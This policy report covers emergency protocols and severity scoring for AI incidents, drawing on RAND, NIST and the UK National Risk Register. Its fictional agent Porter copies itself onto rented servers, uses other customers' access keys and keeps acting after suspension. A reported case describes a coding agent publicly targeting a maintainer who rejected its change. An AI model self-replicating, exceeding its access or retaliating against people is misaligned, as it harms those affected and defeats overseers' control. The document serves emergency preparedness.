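# Emergency response protocols and crisis exercises for severe unintended harm from AI systems

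## What counts as an AI emergency, and why plans for one are being written

An incident involving an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an emergency when it is too serious and too urgent for ordinary management, so the government and the system's developer need a prepared response. An emergency response protocol is the plan for that response, and it sets out who does what, what triggers each action, and who has the authority to take it.

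Governments have long had emergency plans for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks, but have only recently begun to plan for AI. According to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, China became the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level when its February 2025 emergency response plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) that President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring systems at a Politburo study session in April 2025. Australia's government is still evaluating how AI harms fit into its general crisis framework.

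Most other work on AI safety aims at prevention. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on testing models, holding back risky ones and restricting their use, and neglect what institutions would do together if these measures failed. Mengesha argues that organisations underinvest in readiness because a few of them bear most of the costs while the benefits are spread thinly across everybody. This gap matters more if failures are frequent. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the American research institute RAND, thinks that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting feature of economies that rely on autonomous systems.

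### Incident, emergency and crisis

People often use "incident", "emergency" and "crisis" interchangeably. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nguyen distinguished them in a 2025 explainer for The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. As a working definition, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. It becomes an emergency when ordinary management can't cope with it. An emergency becomes a crisis when the plan for it is no longer enough and political leaders have to make decisions nobody prepared for.

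In this invented example, Larkfield is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It sells an agent called Porter that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Hospitals and medicine wholesalers in Britain, Ireland and the Netherlands let Porter order stock and plan deliveries. Larkfield releases an update at nine on a Thursday evening, and during the night Porter starts cancelling orders of insulin and antibiotics that it now classifies as surplus. A night pharmacist in Leeds notices and restores one order. If the trouble had ended there, it would have been a near miss, an incident that could have caused severe harm but that somebody averted.

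By seven on Friday morning, sixty hospitals are running short. Larkfield suspends the hospitals' and wholesalers' Porter accounts, but the cancellations continue because Porter has started copies of its agent program on servers rented from an American cloud provider. These copies reach Larkfield's model with other customers' access keys. Larkfield could stop the cancellations by switching the model off for everyone, including the ambulance dispatchers who depend on it. This is an emergency, and it would become a crisis if the shortage ran into the next week and ministers had to ration insulin without a plan.

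Laws and databases use different thresholds for what counts as an AI incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* compares four definitions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for circumstances that could plausibly lead to it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses and unverified allegations. The EU's AI Act limits "serious incident" to grave results such as a death. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, includes a model's escape from its developer's control among its "critical safety incidents".

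The error the Leeds pharmacist caught would therefore qualify for the database, probably count as a hazard under the OECD definition, and fall outside the EU definition. An emergency planner would still want to know about it, because the same fault is active in the other hospitals. But a broad definition also brings in more unimportant reports. The Future Society, which drew on a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, recommends a broad definition with compulsory reporting for severe incidents and voluntary reporting for near misses.

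### Unintended harm, misuse and loss of control

Harm is unintended when neither the AI system's developer nor its user meant to cause it, as with Porter's cancelled insulin orders. In misuse, someone means to cause harm. Gomez and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese-linked group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries, until Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign.

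Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own. In a minor case from the same collection, a software project's maintainer rejected a change proposed by a coding agent. The agent then researched the maintainer and targeted them in public. Nobody identified the agent's operator or its underlying model.

Some definitions of loss of control are much stricter than this. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which a system must be outside anyone's control and control must be extremely costly or impossible to regain. That definition suits a study of catastrophes better than it suits a duty officer, because at seven on Friday morning nobody at Larkfield knows how costly regaining control will be.

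The three categories also overlap in practice. During 2026 several organisations reported possible rogue behaviour by AI agents. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli startup, which may have mistakenly left a testing environment connected to the public internet. If so, human error and the agents' own actions would both help explain the incidents. Gomez and colleagues report that a network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence planted material in AI training data, and that an audit of ten major chatbots found them repeating the network's narratives 33% of the time. This case mixes the categories differently, because the people behind the websites intended the result but the chatbots' developers and users did not.

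Official categories for AI incidents differ. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed one class for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from misuse or malfunction. The second class would include both the spy and the faulty update. The later *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody directed and that breach its operator's limits. ("Super intelligence" is the document's term for advanced AI.) If an agent obeys commands that an outsider hid in text it read, its actions count as instructed and the case falls mainly under cybersecurity.

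Investigators can apply that test once they have the logs, but responders usually have to act sooner. Gomez and colleagues considered making intent a criterion for escalating an incident but dropped it, because responders can rarely establish intent at the start and don't need it to decide whether to escalate. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report certain outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate. In the Porter case, a bad update and a malicious intruder would look the same to a hospital pharmacy, and either would bring in the same developer, cloud provider and officials.

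The cause of an emergency matters later on. If someone misused an AI system, there is a culprit to find. Gruetzemacher argues that accidental loss of control suits automatic cut-offs, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, but that a system actively working against its operators calls for a deliberate series of escalating measures.

### Who can see the problem, and who can stop it

At least seven kinds of organisation would take part in the response. Their exact powers vary by country, but what each knows and can do is broadly as follows.

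| Party | What it can see | What it can do | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Model logs, test results, recent changes | Undo an update, suspend accounts, withdraw a hosted model | A view of the harm outside its own systems |
| Cloud provider | Who rents which servers, and how heavily they use them | Stop servers and cut their connections | Knowledge of what the software on them is for |
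| Organisations using the system | The harm itself, as it happens | Revoke the agent's access and go back to manual work | Insight into the model, or into other users' troubles |
| Regulator | Reports that the law obliges firms to file | Give binding orders within its remit | Enough technical staff to interpret the reports |
| AI safety or security institute | How models behave in tests, often before release | Diagnose the fault and advise | Powers of enforcement |
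| Cyber agency | Attacks and breaches across many networks | Warn operators and help to expel intruders | A clear role where there is no intruder |
| Central crisis staff | Consequences across all ministries | Convene ministers, set priorities, call on emergency services | Technical evidence of its own |

Two of these gaps were raised in discussions that The Future Society summarised. Developers understand the model's behaviour and the organisations that deploy it see its effects, but confidentiality clauses in their contracts typically keep each from seeing the other's data. The safety institutes have the best technical knowledge in government but can't compel anyone to act. Companies give them early access to models voluntarily, and that access would be at risk if the institutes could punish them. Regulators can punish companies but often lack the technical knowledge to assess what they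 find.

Gomez and colleagues argue that for most types of AI incident, the developer is almost the only one who can see the danger before harm occurs, and also has the least reason to report it. RAND's European crisis exercises support this. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, reports that governments in the simulations depended on whatever the developer chose to share.

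On the Friday morning of the Porter case, the pharmacists know that insulin is missing, Larkfield knows that it changed the model, and the cloud provider knows that somebody rented an unusual number of servers overnight. None of them alone has grounds to declare a national emergency, but the three facts together are alarming. A joint protocol exists to combine such facts within hours and to settle beforehand who acts on them.

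### RAND's study and the parts of a protocol

In July 2025 RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study of how prepared governments and developers were for loss of control. It starts from warning signs that researchers had already seen in advanced models: deception, self-preservation and a capacity to replicate without human help. It then examines detection, escalation and containment. These are also the main parts of an emergency protocol, including one for unintended harm in which nobody has lost control.

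Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or on its best warning signs. Governments relied on developers to test models before release and monitor them afterwards, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use, and models that anyone can download and modify are even harder to monitor. RAND's researchers want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, developers to standardise their tests, and governments to improve information sharing, including on who holds large amounts of computing power. In a protocol, this becomes a list of warning signs, each with a named person to watch for it and a number to call. For Porter, the sign might be a sudden rise in cancelled orders at several unrelated customers.

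The study found that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and that there was no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. It advises governments to consider compulsory reporting and to provide disclosure channels and protection for employees who raise concerns. So the escalation part of a protocol needs a trigger, an office that receives the alert at any hour, and a person with the authority to declare the next level. It also needs a severity scale, which can draw on a country's general risk planning, such as Britain's National Risk Register.

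Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls, malware detection and similar safeguards are essential but may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. They ask developers to prepare fast, flexible measures, and governments to help protect model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A protocol should therefore list the available measures from the narrowest to the most drastic, and state for each who can carry it out, who must approve it and whom it would hurt. Larkfield's options range from undoing the update to switching off the model, and someone should have told the ambulance services before Friday that a shutdown was possible.

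Later work adds to these three phases. Gruetzemacher adds verification after detection, to confirm that the alarm is genuine, and recovery at the end. He also splits the response into containing the system and removing the threat, because relaxing containment before the threat is removed brings the danger back. NIST, NSA and CISA divide their ten practices into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Preparation includes drills and technical limits on what an agent can access.

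Parts of RAND's diagnosis are now out of date. Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points to SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as frameworks that now oblige developers to assess and mitigate loss of control. The American agencies have since defined a control incident and a near miss, but their practices are voluntary and address companies. The agencies also list severity scores as future work, so the threshold that Somani and colleagues looked for in 2025 is still partly missing.

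### Whether existing plans would be enough

The main objection to writing plans for AI emergencies is that governments and companies already have emergency plans. Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer who advises companies on data and cyber matters, tells large firms in *Thought for the week* to add an AI procedure to their existing plan rather than write a standalone playbook. He argues that a new process would add burden and confusion, that AI incidents overlap with cyber and privacy ones, and that the people who have practised the existing plan know how to use it.

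The same reasoning partly applies to states. The United States has had a National Cyber Incident Response Plan since 2016, and *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews) describes a draft update with six levels of severity. The highest level covers an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives, and an AI agent that brought down a power grid could well meet that description. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) traces cyber response itself to systems that governments had built for natural hazards and other emergencies.

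However, NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cyber incidents, which target a computer system. An agent might make unauthorised payments or move physical machinery without breaking into anything. In a small pilot, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) assessed the government capabilities needed in a range of AI crises. They judged that existing institutions could partly absorb crises involving cyberattacks or biology, but not loss of control. The team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, did the rating itself, and says it considers the results tentative.

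Their questions are more useful than the ratings. They imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers would be needed to stop it. In the Porter case, a health emergency plan can ration the remaining insulin, and a cyber agency can help trace the stolen access keys. Somebody must also be able to order Larkfield to switch off a model that ambulance dispatchers need, or get an American cloud provider to shut down a customer's servers within hours. Where an official already holds those powers, an annex to the existing plan may be enough. Where nobody does, a separate AI plan won't create them, because that takes legislation.

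## Rating how severe an AI incident is with the UK National Risk Register's criteria

Officials have to judge how severe an AI incident is before they use an emergency plan. The American agencies that defined a control incident have deferred severity scores, so a government that wants a scale now will probably borrow one from its general emergency planning. Britain's scale is a good model because the government publishes much of its method. The National Risk Register, or UK register, is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register covers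 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

### From a scenario to an impact score

Each risk in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) belongs to a department or agency, which starts by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible form of the event after officials set aside highly unlikely variations. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The scenarios are for planning and don't predict what will most likely happen. The government wants a representative set of scenarios rather than one for every possible disaster, because many emergencies have the same consequences, such as mass casualties or the loss of a critical service, and it can prepare for those whatever the cause.

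The owners then assess the harm along seven dimensions:

- **Human welfare:** deaths directly attributable to the event, casualties (which include illness, injury and mental health effects), and the need for evacuation and shelter.
- **Behaviour:** changes in how people act, and public outrage.
- **Essential services:** disruption to healthcare, transport, education, finance, food, water, energy, telecommunications, emergency services and government services.
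- **Economy:** financial damage, including lost working hours.
- **Environment:** damage to the natural environment.
- **Security:** effects on the police, armed forces, border security and criminal justice.
- **International order:** damage to foreign relations, international development and international law, and the displacement of people across borders.

Each of the seven dimensions gets a score from 0 to 5 for the scope, scale and duration of the harm the scenario could foreseeably cause. Officials combine these scores into one impact score from 1 to 5. The government publishes example thresholds for only three measures.

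| Impact score | Fatalities | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

These figures are from the January 2025 edition and are the same in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023). For the July 2026 edition, Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a moderate rating as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds, which matches level 3. In the casualty column, 17 and 18 fall in both level 1 and level 2, and 400 falls in both level 3 and level 4. Level 1's upper limit of 18 is probably an error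 for 16, since the other upper limits rise fivefold from one level to the next.

The scale is logarithmic. The upper limit for deaths rises fivefold with each level, from 8 to 40 to 200 to 1,000, and economic cost rises tenfold. This lets planners put a rail crash and a pandemic on the same chart, but the levels are wide, so an incident with 45 deaths scores the same as one with 190.

### Likelihood and expert challenge

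The government also scores how likely each scenario is to occur at least once within a set period. A chance below 0.2% scores 1, and chances of 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25% score 2, 3, 4 and 5. The bands also rise in roughly fivefold steps. The top band starts as low as 25% because all the scenarios are fairly unlikely.

The assessment period is two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, and five years for all other risks, because the government says malicious threats can change much faster. Departments use data, modelling and expert analysis to assess accidents and natural hazards. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of the likely targets.

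Both kinds of risk appear on the same matrix, but they are assessed over different periods, which affects their scores. If an AI outage has a 2% chance of happening in any one year, the chance of at least one is about 9.6% over five years, which scores 4, and about 4% over two years, which scores 3. An accidental outage would therefore get a higher likelihood score than a deliberate one with the same yearly odds.

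Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies review the ratings. They fill gaps in the evidence, point out uncertainty and look for inconsistencies between scores. Each score has a confidence rating, and the charts for individual risks show the range of uncertainty as a line extending from the dot. Some risks are too sensitive to show individually, so the government groups them and plots the average.

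### Scoring the Porter case

To score the fictional Porter case, we need a full outcome. Suppose the cancelled insulin orders were the first sign of a wider fault. Many customers also let Porter administer their servers, and later on Friday morning the same update makes it lock staff out of hospital and payment systems across Britain. The lockout lasts three days. Sixty people die because their care comes too late, another 150 fall ill or are injured, and losses reach £600 million.

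Under the published thresholds, 60 deaths, 150 casualties and £600 million each score level 3. The other scores below are judgements.

| Dimension | What happens in the fictional case | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 60 deaths and 150 casualties, no evacuation | 3 | Published thresholds |
| Essential services | Hospitals and payments fail across the country for three days | 4 | Judgement |
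| Economy | £600 million in losses | 3 | Published thresholds |
| Behaviour | Queues for cash, public anger, some patients avoid hospitals | 2 | Judgement |
| Security | Extra police work at shops and cash machines | 1 | Judgement |
| International order | Brief friction with other governments over a shutdown | 1 | Judgement |
| Environment | No damage | 0 | Judgement |

The score for essential services is the most debatable. Two services on the government's list fail nationwide at the same time, which supports a high score, but both recover within days and hospitals can do some of their work on paper. A cautious official might choose 3. If Larkfield had to switch its model off for everyone and ambulance dispatch also failed, 5 would be defensible.

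Even the number of deaths is uncertain, because the government counts deaths "directly attributable" to an event, and doctors may disagree about whether a stroke patient would have survived if the scan had been on time. If they attributed only 40 of the 60 deaths to the outage, the fatality score would fall to 2, but the casualties alone would still reach level 3.

### How the combining rule changes the result

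Under the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015), officials scored deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact from 0 to 5, then took the mean of the five scores. The 2023 and 2025 editions mention a combined score but give no formula. The government's 2026 guide gives no formula either, but describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences across seven dimensions". The natural reading is that the highest score decides the result, or nearly does.

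The choice of rule matters a lot for the Porter case. In the 2015 row below, the failure of hospitals and payments counts as social disruption, and the public's reaction counts as psychological impact.

| Rule | Calculation | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five scores used in 2015 | (3 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 2) ÷ 5 | 3.0, moderate |
| Mean of today's seven scores | (3 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 7 | 2.0, limited |
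| Highest of today's seven scores | 4 | 4, significant |

In the 2025 edition's matrix, wildfires and rail accidents have an impact of 2, while coastal flooding and a failure of the gas supply have an impact of 4. So the same three days would be rated as severe as either a rail accident or coastal flooding, depending on how the impact score is calculated.

A mean underrates incidents whose harm falls mostly under one or a few criteria. The Porter case's mean drops from 3 on the older list to 2 on the newer one, largely because the newer list adds the environment, security and international order, where the case involves little harm. An incident in which an AI system killed 1,500 people and did no other damage would score 5 on human welfare and 0 on everything else, giving a mean of 0.7, which is less than "minor".

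The logarithmic scale is another reason to prefer the highest score to the mean, because averaging the scores is very different from adding up the harm. If, as a simplification, a score of 1 stands for one unit of harm on every dimension and each further point multiplies the harm by five, then a score of 2 is 5 units, 3 is 25 and 4 is 125. The Porter case adds up to 125 + 25 + 25 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 182 units, equivalent to a score of about 4.2. The failure of essential services contributes more than two thirds of that total, so the highest score is a much better summary than the mean.

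The simplification assumes that a point of economic damage is as bad as a point of human harm, which many people would dispute. The highest-score rule also makes the result depend on a single judgement. If an official rated essential services at 3, the overall result would fall to moderate, and at 5 it would rise to catastrophic. Either change would move the mean by only 0.14. An official with an interest in the outcome, such as one whose department sponsors the AI industry, could try to change the result by arguing over that one score.

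For AI emergencies, using the highest score as the overall rating still seems the better rule, because an AI agent may badly damage one critical service without affecting others. But officials should report all seven scores along with the overall one, because a minister who sees only an overall 4 can't tell whether the response needs the health service or the army.

### Where AI stands in the UK register

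The register covers acute risks, distinct events that may need an emergency response. The government has classed AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life. It assesses chronic risks separately, in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, because they cause harm themselves and also make acute risks more likely and more serious. Climate change, for example, makes severe weather worse. Whenever officials update the register, the owner of each acute risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, affect that risk.

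The 2026 guide's example for AI is misuse in cyberattacks, which AI can automate, speed up and make possible for less skilled attackers. The guide is much less specific about unintended harm from AI systems.

The government judges that scores based on probability work poorly for risks on the chronic list, so it assesses them by other methods. It also tends to respond to them with changes in policy and strategy instead of emergency measures. This approach suits a slow decline in the quality of public information, but it gives a duty officer very little to use during an incident.

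The July 2026 edition has a new acute entry, "digital resilience failure", that fits the Porter case fairly well. It draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, caused by a fault at the security company CrowdStrike. The UK government rates it 4 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which means a 5–25% chance within five years. Infosecurity Magazine reports wide uncertainty ranges, from moderate to catastrophic for impact and from 1% to above 25% for likelihood. The scenario includes the shutdown of communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems. Under the highest-score rule, the Porter case also scores 4 for overall impact, though it disrupts fewer services.

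The additions that the guide describes include no such entry for loss of control. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's emergency planning, whether the register's next edition would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) made no commitment. He said that the government keeps all the register's risks under review, that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, and that the technology department has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

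Events soon called that position into question. In September, the minister for AI told Parliament that in several cases over the summer, AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had all reported such incidents. In October, the government announced that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the announcement, warns that a major incident of this kind could develop faster and spread wider than those that governments are set up to handle. The government is also considering whether its cyber security bill should address loss of control.

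The case against a separate entry is reasonable, because the government plans for consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital without working computers needs much the same help whether an AI agent or an ordinary software fault locked it out, and an entry for every possible cause would make the register unusable. But adding a loss-of-control scenario would require a named owner, a published score and regular review by outside experts. It would also give local planners, who work from the national assessment, a scenario to plan for.

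The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) complements the National Risk Register with a more detailed comparison of health risks. The technology department's AI risk register could do the same for AI risks if emergency planners outside the department could use it.

### Criticisms of ranking by likelihood and impact

The register's method has drawn criticism for years, and much of it applies more strongly to AI. In 2021 a House of Lords committee on risk planning objected that the assessment looked only two years ahead and gave too little attention to unlikely but extreme risks. The Royal Academy of Engineering also reviewed the method for the government. In the 2023 edition, the UK government extended the assessment period to five years for non-malicious risks, kept it at two years for malicious ones, and moved chronic risks to a separate process.

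Five years is a better period for floods, which have a long historical record, but it helps less with AI because the systems change so much in that time. Narayan cites tests in which the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that pace continued, the tasks would be about 28 times longer in two years and about 4,000 times longer in five. Nobody can estimate the failure rate of those future systems from the record of today's, so a five-year likelihood for an AI accident is mostly a guess. A two-year estimate would be somewhat more reliable, which reverses the government's reasoning about accidents and attacks.

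The method also doesn't distinguish between very unlikely events. Officials discard highly unlikely variations when they write a scenario, and they give every probability below 0.2% the same score of 1. A scenario with odds of one in 600 therefore gets the same likelihood score as one with odds of one in a million, even though its expected harm is more than a thousand times greater if both would do equal damage. Experts disagree about whether the odds of the most extreme forms of loss of control are negligible or substantial, and officials in effect settle that dispute before scoring starts, when they decide whether to discard those forms as highly unlikely.

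Critics have also objected to planning around a single scenario. Until 2023, the government's worst case for a pandemic was an illness similar to influenza. Officials assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other airborne diseases. Britain's official Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended that officials rely less on single worst-case scenarios and consider a wider range of scenarios. The Royal Academy of Engineering had also called for multiple scenarios in 2023.

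The government has accepted part of this criticism. It replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario in 2023, and the scenario in the 2026 edition is an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill. In a July 2025 update on its response to the Inquiry, the UK government (2025) promised to review the method and look at how to give variations and additional scenarios more prominence. It had set up five expert advisory groups to challenge the assumptions behind the ratings and planned three more. It had also started work with the Academy on a pilot to assess both the impact of a broader range of scenarios and the country's ability to respond to them.

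The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. The new digital entry takes its lessons from a 2024 outage in which defective software disabled computers. Engineers could repair the machines one by one because the fault did nothing new while they worked. In the Porter case, copies of the agent are still running on rented servers and may lock a system again an hour after staff have restored it. A plan based on the 2024 outage would send everyone to repair hospital computers without assigning anyone to find the copies.

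A good rating also doesn't guarantee good preparation. The government had identified pandemics as a key risk well before 2020, but the Institute for Government, a British think tank, found that departments had failed to plan for economic support. The Academy's pilot is promising because it covers what the country could do about a scenario as well as how bad the scenario would be. Some planners disregard likelihood altogether when they choose what to prepare for.

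### What the criteria capture and miss about AI

Once an incident has begun, its likelihood no longer matters, but the impact scale is still useful. The scale's main strength is that scores don't depend on the cause. A health official can score the Porter case on Friday without knowing whether a bad update, an intruder or an agent acting on its own is responsible. The scale also lets ministers compare AI incidents with other emergencies. If there is a flood the same weekend, they can use the scores to see which event deserves more of their attention, which they couldn't do with a scale designed only for AI.

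The scale is poorly suited to mental harm that affects many people slightly. The government counts mental health effects as casualties, but the published thresholds are only numbers of people and don't indicate how ill a person must be to count. Suppose a faulty update makes a popular chatbot encourage the anxieties of 50,000 vulnerable users, each of whom becomes a little worse over several months. The incident is catastrophic if they all count as casualties, since the threshold is 2,000, but its casualty score is 0 if none of them is ill enough to count. The harm also has no clear beginning, so officials may treat it as a chronic problem and never score it.

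Another weakness is that the government's scores focus on effects within Britain, even when the event happens elsewhere. If Porter also caused 150 deaths in Ireland and the Netherlands, the British score for human welfare would stay at 3, and those deaths would count only indirectly, through the damage to international relations. This focus is understandable for a flood, but a hosted AI model can fail in many countries at once. An incident with 30 deaths in each of ten countries would score 2 for fatalities in every national assessment, while the total of 300 would score 4. Governments would have to pool their figures to see that they faced a significant emergency.

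The hardest problem is timing, because the register's scenarios describe a complete event and responders see only the start of one. At seven on Friday morning, sixty hospitals are short of insulin, no one is known to have died, and the lockout has not begun. An official who scored only the harm so far might rate the incident 1. Deaths from delayed care are also slow to appear in the figures, so the fatality score could stay low for days after the outcome has become unavoidable.

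The register's definition partly resolves this, because severity is scored by the harm that a scenario could foreseeably cause. A duty officer can likewise estimate the worst plausible outcome over the next day or so and give a range, much as the government draws lines of uncertainty on its charts. On Friday at seven, the officer might enter "1 now, 2 to 4 by tomorrow". To narrow that range, the government needs facts from Larkfield, such as how many hospitals let Porter administer their servers and whether the company can undo the update.

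## Choosing the scenarios and response capabilities to prepare

No government can prepare for every AI emergency, so officials have to set priorities. They usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and write plans for those at the top. The alternative, capability-based planning, is to identify what the government would need to do in many different emergencies and build the abilities, called response capabilities, that would help in most of them. One example is the ability to get a cloud provider to shut down a customer's servers within an hour.

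A plan for one specific risk can be very detailed, but much of that detail is wasted if a different emergency occurs, as Britain found when it had planned for influenza but faced Covid-19. General response capabilities depend less on a correct forecast, but no government can afford all of them, and they may be too general for a particular emergency.

Britain uses both methods. In its Resilience Action Plan, the UK Government (2025) explains that each risk in the classified assessment has a lead department that plans for it, and that the government also works on general resilience because it can't perfectly predict how risks will unfold. The Cabinet Office has written a central operational plan for each catastrophic risk, and the government says it has also mapped existing capabilities for cascading effects to find gaps.

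The case for planning around response capabilities is stronger for AI than for floods. Mengesha and colleagues point out that experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude and that new model abilities can appear abruptly, so any ranking of scenarios by likelihood rests on very weak numbers. It is much easier to say what a government would need if a given event happened today. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* similarly describes a search for "no regret" investments, which would benefit societies whether or not a new AI risk materialises.

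### Building the scenarios and the list of capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues published a method in August 2026 that starts with a library of scenarios in four threat classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks. Within each class, they vary three yes-or-no features, which they call axes.

| Threat class | Three axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI in few hands or widely spread? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI begun to improve itself? |
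| Concentration of power | Did somebody intend the outcome? Was the actor authorised to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Did somebody intend the outcome? Was the actor authorised? Is the AI in few hands or widely spread? |
| AI and cyber | Did somebody intend the outcome? Is the AI in few hands or widely spread? Does the AI act without human approval? |

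Three yes-or-no axes give 2³ = 8 combinations per class, or 32 across the four classes. The pilot library is slightly smaller, with 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both counts). The team chose scenarios for maximum variety rather than likelihood. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, it preferred the more severe.

The Porter case fits the loss-of-control class because many hospitals use the agent, the harm is tangible, and the agent isn't improving itself. A planner who cares only about unintended harm could keep all eight loss-of-control combinations and the unintended half of the other three classes, which leaves 20 of the 32. But a government preparing for unintended harm should also add a class for malfunctions in which nobody loses control, such as an update that makes every hospital's agent miscalculate doses until the developer withdraws it, because none of the four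 classes covers them.

Each capability in the method pairs a function with a target. For example, "contain" plus "compute" means the ability to cut off computing power, and "contain" plus "deployment" means the ability to restrict a model already in use. The team lists 65 such pairs and rates each one against each scenario, using three yes-or-no tests, called gates, and two three-point scales.

| Criterion | Symbol | Question | Values |
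|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable | A | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | 0 or 1 |
| Deployable | D | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | 0 or 1 |
| Necessary | N | Would the response fail without it, for lack of a substitute? | 0 or 1 |
| Effectiveness | E | How much would it change the course of the crisis? | 1 negligible, 2 partial, 3 major |
| Externalities | X | How much harm would using it do? | 1 low, 2 significant, 3 severe |

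Every scenario also has a severity score, S, which is 1 for a national disaster, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

The ratings depend heavily on when the government acts. Raters therefore divide a scenario into points in time and look for the earliest one at which the action is needed, a well-meaning government would know to take it, and it could reach its target. In the Porter case, nobody needs to cut off servers when the first hospital loses an order on Thursday night. By seven on Friday, the copies are running on rented machines and Larkfield can tell officials so, so raters assess effectiveness, necessity and externalities at that point. They rate deployability at the last moment before delay makes the action less effective or more harmful, which here is later on Friday morning, just before the hospital lockout. If officials couldn't find a legal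 power and a contact at the provider by then, D is 0.

### Two decision rules and a small example

Once the ratings exist, a government can apply whatever decision rule suits its attitude to risk. Under the no-regret rule, it counts the scenarios in which a capability c is applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful:

No-regret(c) = |{s : A = 1 and E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of scenarios s for which this is true". Under the insurance rule, the government counts only grave scenarios in which the capability is at least partly effective and has no substitute:

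Insurance(c) = |{s : N = 1 and E ≥ 2 and S ≥ 2}|

Mengesha and colleagues describe insurance as covering only the worst case, but this formula includes global catastrophes as well as existential ones. They used the stricter condition S = 3 for the worst-case ranking in their pilot.

The following ratings are invented for illustration. "Mobilise institutions" means bringing ministries, regulators and the developer under one command within hours, and "contain compute" means ordering cloud providers to stop particular servers.

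| Scenario | S | Mobilise institutions | Contain compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter cancels orders and copies itself | 1 | A1 D1 N1 E2 X1 | A1 D0 N1 E3 X2 |
| An unreleased model spreads to servers in many countries | 3 | A1 D0 N1 E2 X1 | A1 D0 N1 E3 X3 |
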